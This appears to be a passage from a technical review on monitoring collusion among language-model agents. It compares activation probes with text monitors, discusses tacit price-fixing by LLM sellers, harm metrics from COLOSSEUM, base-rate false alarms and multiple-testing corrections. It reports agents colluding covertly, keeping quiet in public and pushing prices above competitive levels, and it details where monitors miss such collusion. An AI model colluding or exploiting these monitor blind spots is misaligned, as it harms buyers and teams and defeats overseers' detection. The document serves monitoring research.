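Removing the instructions also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of its drop to 0.61. But it can't explain the whole drop, because another probe still reached 0.73 after the same removal. That probe's training data came from agents who all received the same prompt and chose freely whether to collude, so it had to learn something about the choice itself. It detected only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

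The study also shows why comparisons between probes and text monitors can mislead. At 1% false positives, the best probe caught 86% of attempts, while the best monitor the researchers could build from the agents' public positions caught 5%. Most of that gap reflects how little evidence the public discussion contained, since in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Much of the probe's advantage came from detecting the secret instruction.

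The researchers did not test synergy or transfer entropy. Both would need the same controls, and four messages per agent are far too few to estimate either one unless the monitor pools many runs.

### Counting attempts or successes

Only 412 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, where success means that every colluder voted for the target. If researchers count only successes as collusion, the votes become part of the definition, and any monitor that sees them looks excellent. Counting only successes also favours monitors that read the discussion, because colluders kept quiet about the target in only 19% of successful attempts, compared with about 84% of failed ones.

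The study therefore counts every attempt and scores it before the vote. This is the better choice for a monitor because warnings should come in time, and because a pair that fails with one committee may succeed with the next. But the study counts a run as an attempt whenever agents received the instruction to collude. In about 15% of the collusion runs, an automatic check found that the supposed colluders had made no private deal and had not voted for the target. The best probe flagged 59% of these runs, and the scoring counts those flags as correct. Reporting such runs separately would be fairer.

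### Collusion through incentives alone

Sellers who can see each other's prices can collude without a hidden channel. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a market with four language-model sellers. The table gives each seller's profit per round.

| Prices | Profit |
|---|---|
| All four charge the competitive price of 1.33 | 0.08 |
| All four charge the monopoly price of 2.05 | 0.20 |
| One charges 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 | 0.34 for that seller, 0.08 for each of the others |

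Undercutting gains a seller 0.14 in the first round. If the others respond by cutting their prices and the market settles at the competitive level, the seller loses 0.12 per round and is worse off after two such rounds. A seller that expects this response has a good reason to keep its price high, even if nobody has promised or threatened anything.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found behaviour consistent with this reasoning in language models. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-term profit and showed it both sellers' prices from recent rounds, but did not mention collusion or say that its rival was a computer. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The agents tended to answer a low price with low prices for several rounds. When the researchers reset the market to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes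 with ones about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more, which is good evidence that the aim of avoiding price wars helped keep prices high.

How much extra profit the agents earn depends on the model. In Lee's markets, each with four copies of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, a small Gemini model captured 72%, and a small DeepSeek model captured 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none because its prices drifted above the monopoly level. Markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive overall, so high prices that persist after a change of model are weak evidence of a shared code.

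Measures of influence may not track this kind of collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) used Granger causality, a regression method closely related to transfer entropy, to test for links between sellers, where a link means that one seller's past prices helped to predict another's. In a typical three-seller market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest collusion score but only one of six possible links. GPT-5 was somewhat less collusive and had all six. Llama 3.1 8B, which priced far below the competitive level, most often had the same kind of network as Sonnet. There were only six runs per model, but the results give a monitor little reason to treat more links as a sign of more collusion.

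This kind of collusion would also pass the public-history comparison in the first table. An outsider running the same model, with the same price history and goal, would probably react as the original seller did. The comparison would correctly show no secret channel, but the buyers would still overpay.

A more useful experiment changes what the sellers see or what they are told. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents kept prices high when they set one price per round based on a raw history that included rivals' prices. Agents that periodically chose a range of prices based on summaries of their own profits moved towards competitive prices. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing rivals' prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling agents to avoid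 collusion brought prices below the competitive level, close to cost.

### Measuring harm with Colosseum

When the channel is public and the incentives are ordinary, a monitor can measure the damage instead. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, do this for teams that should be pursuing a common objective, such as allocating software tasks or scheduling hospital patients. If F is the team's score, its regret is

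regret = F(normal operation) − F(what the team did)

A coalition counts as collusive if its choices make this loss at least as large as a chosen threshold. Another measure, coalition advantage, shows who bears the cost. It compares how much reward each agent missed by not choosing its own best action, given what everyone else did:

coalition advantage = average missed by outsiders − average missed by members

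If the outsiders missed 3 points each and the members missed 1, the coalition advantage is 2.

These tests measure harm rather than dependence. Regret can be high when two agents make the same honest mistake, and it is zero when colluders enrich themselves without hurting the team. In the hospital task, the team's regret stayed close to normal when agents were instructed to covertly favour their coalition and one of them controlled shared resources. Coalition advantage usually exposed these agents, but calculating it requires knowing who is in the coalition.

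In the paper's main experiment, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel but no suggestion that they collude. Across 19 models, a language-model judge's collusion rating rose by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. Coalition advantage was higher in 11 of the 19 models (58%), but a count at least that high would occur about a third of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely.

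A larger follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini found a significant increase in coalition advantage, but the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high. They also acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of being able to talk more. Giving the pair an extra public channel would be a useful control.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 groups collude. A test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 8 of them along with about 500 honest groups, so only about 1.6% of the flagged groups would be colluding.

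| Test | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power, 5% false positives | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 45% power, 1% false positives | 4.5 | about 100 | 4% |
| 80% power, 0.1% false positives | 8 | about 10 | 44% |
| 21% power, 0.04% false positives | 2 | 4 | 34% |

The second row uses the figures for the probe trained on free choices. The last row shows how much power a stricter threshold loses if the monitor doesn't collect more data. Flagging two sellers when they agree in at least 15 of 20 rounds, or in at most 5, gives about 80% power against a true agreement rate of 80%. Getting below 0.1% false positives would require a threshold of at least 18 agreements or at most 2, which would reduce the power to 21%. Restoring 80% power would take just under 50 rounds in total.

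Showing that a false-positive rate is this low also requires many honest runs. Even with no false alarms, it takes about 3,000 independent honest runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. NARCBench's Transfer tasks have at most 36 honest runs per set, so their detection rates "at 1% false positives" are actually rates at thresholds that happened to flag none of those runs.

A threshold set on one task may produce more false positives on another. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, a threshold set for 1% false positives on committee votes gave 2.5% on code review, and one set for 1% on code review gave 4.0% on committee votes. Among 10,000 honest groups, that would mean about 250 or 400 false alarms instead of 100.

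### Correcting for many pairs and triplets

A monitor can also raise many false alarms within a single group if it tests each pair or triplet of agents separately. Fifty agents form 2,450 ordered pairs and 19,600 triplets. At a 5% false-positive rate, a group with no links would produce about 120 false alarms from pairs and 980 from triplets.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-positive rate by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false alarm among the pairs to 5%, each pair needs a p-value below 0.05/2,450, or about 0.00002. For triplets, the threshold is about 0.0000026. A permutation test needs at least 49,000 shuffles per pair and 392,000 per triplet to reach these thresholds, which is often impractical.

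A better option is to test the highest score in the group:

1. Compute the score for every pair in the real data.
2. Make a surrogate group by taking each agent from a different run with the same inputs.
3. Compute every pair's score in the surrogate group and keep only the highest.
4. Repeat this many times, and flag a real pair only if its score exceeds 95% of those highest scores.

This needs only about a thousand surrogate groups, and it accounts for the overlap between pairs that share a member. It works best if all the scores are on the same scale, since otherwise a few noisy pairs will set the threshold for all pairs.

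If the monitor can tolerate some false alarms, it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected *share* of flagged pairs that are false. The monitor sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that satisfies

p(k) ≤ (k/m) × q

where k is its place in the list and q is the allowed share. It then flags that pair and every pair above it in the list. With 2,450 pairs and q = 10%, a lone link needs a p-value below 0.00004, but if 20 pairs stand out, the twentieth needs only 0.0008. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which pairs of agents in one group may not be.

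Correcting for multiple tests within each group doesn't solve the base-rate problem. If each group still has a 5% chance of a false alarm after correction, 10,000 groups will produce about 500 false alarms. To reduce that to about 10, each group's chance would have to be 0.1%, which means a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0000004 when testing pairs.

### Following up an alarm

Testing flagged groups again on fresh data can remove many false alarms. If the 508 groups flagged by the 5% test are tested again, about 6 colluding groups and 25 honest ones remain. After a third round, about 5 colluding groups and 1 honest one remain.

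This calculation assumes that the false alarms are due to chance. If two honest agents score high because they run on the same model, they will score high every time. The follow-up should therefore control for the most likely innocent cause, for example by using an outsider with the same role or a partner from another run as the comparison. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar two-step process in human markets, where statistical screens of prices and bids flag suspicious firms and auditors then investigate them.
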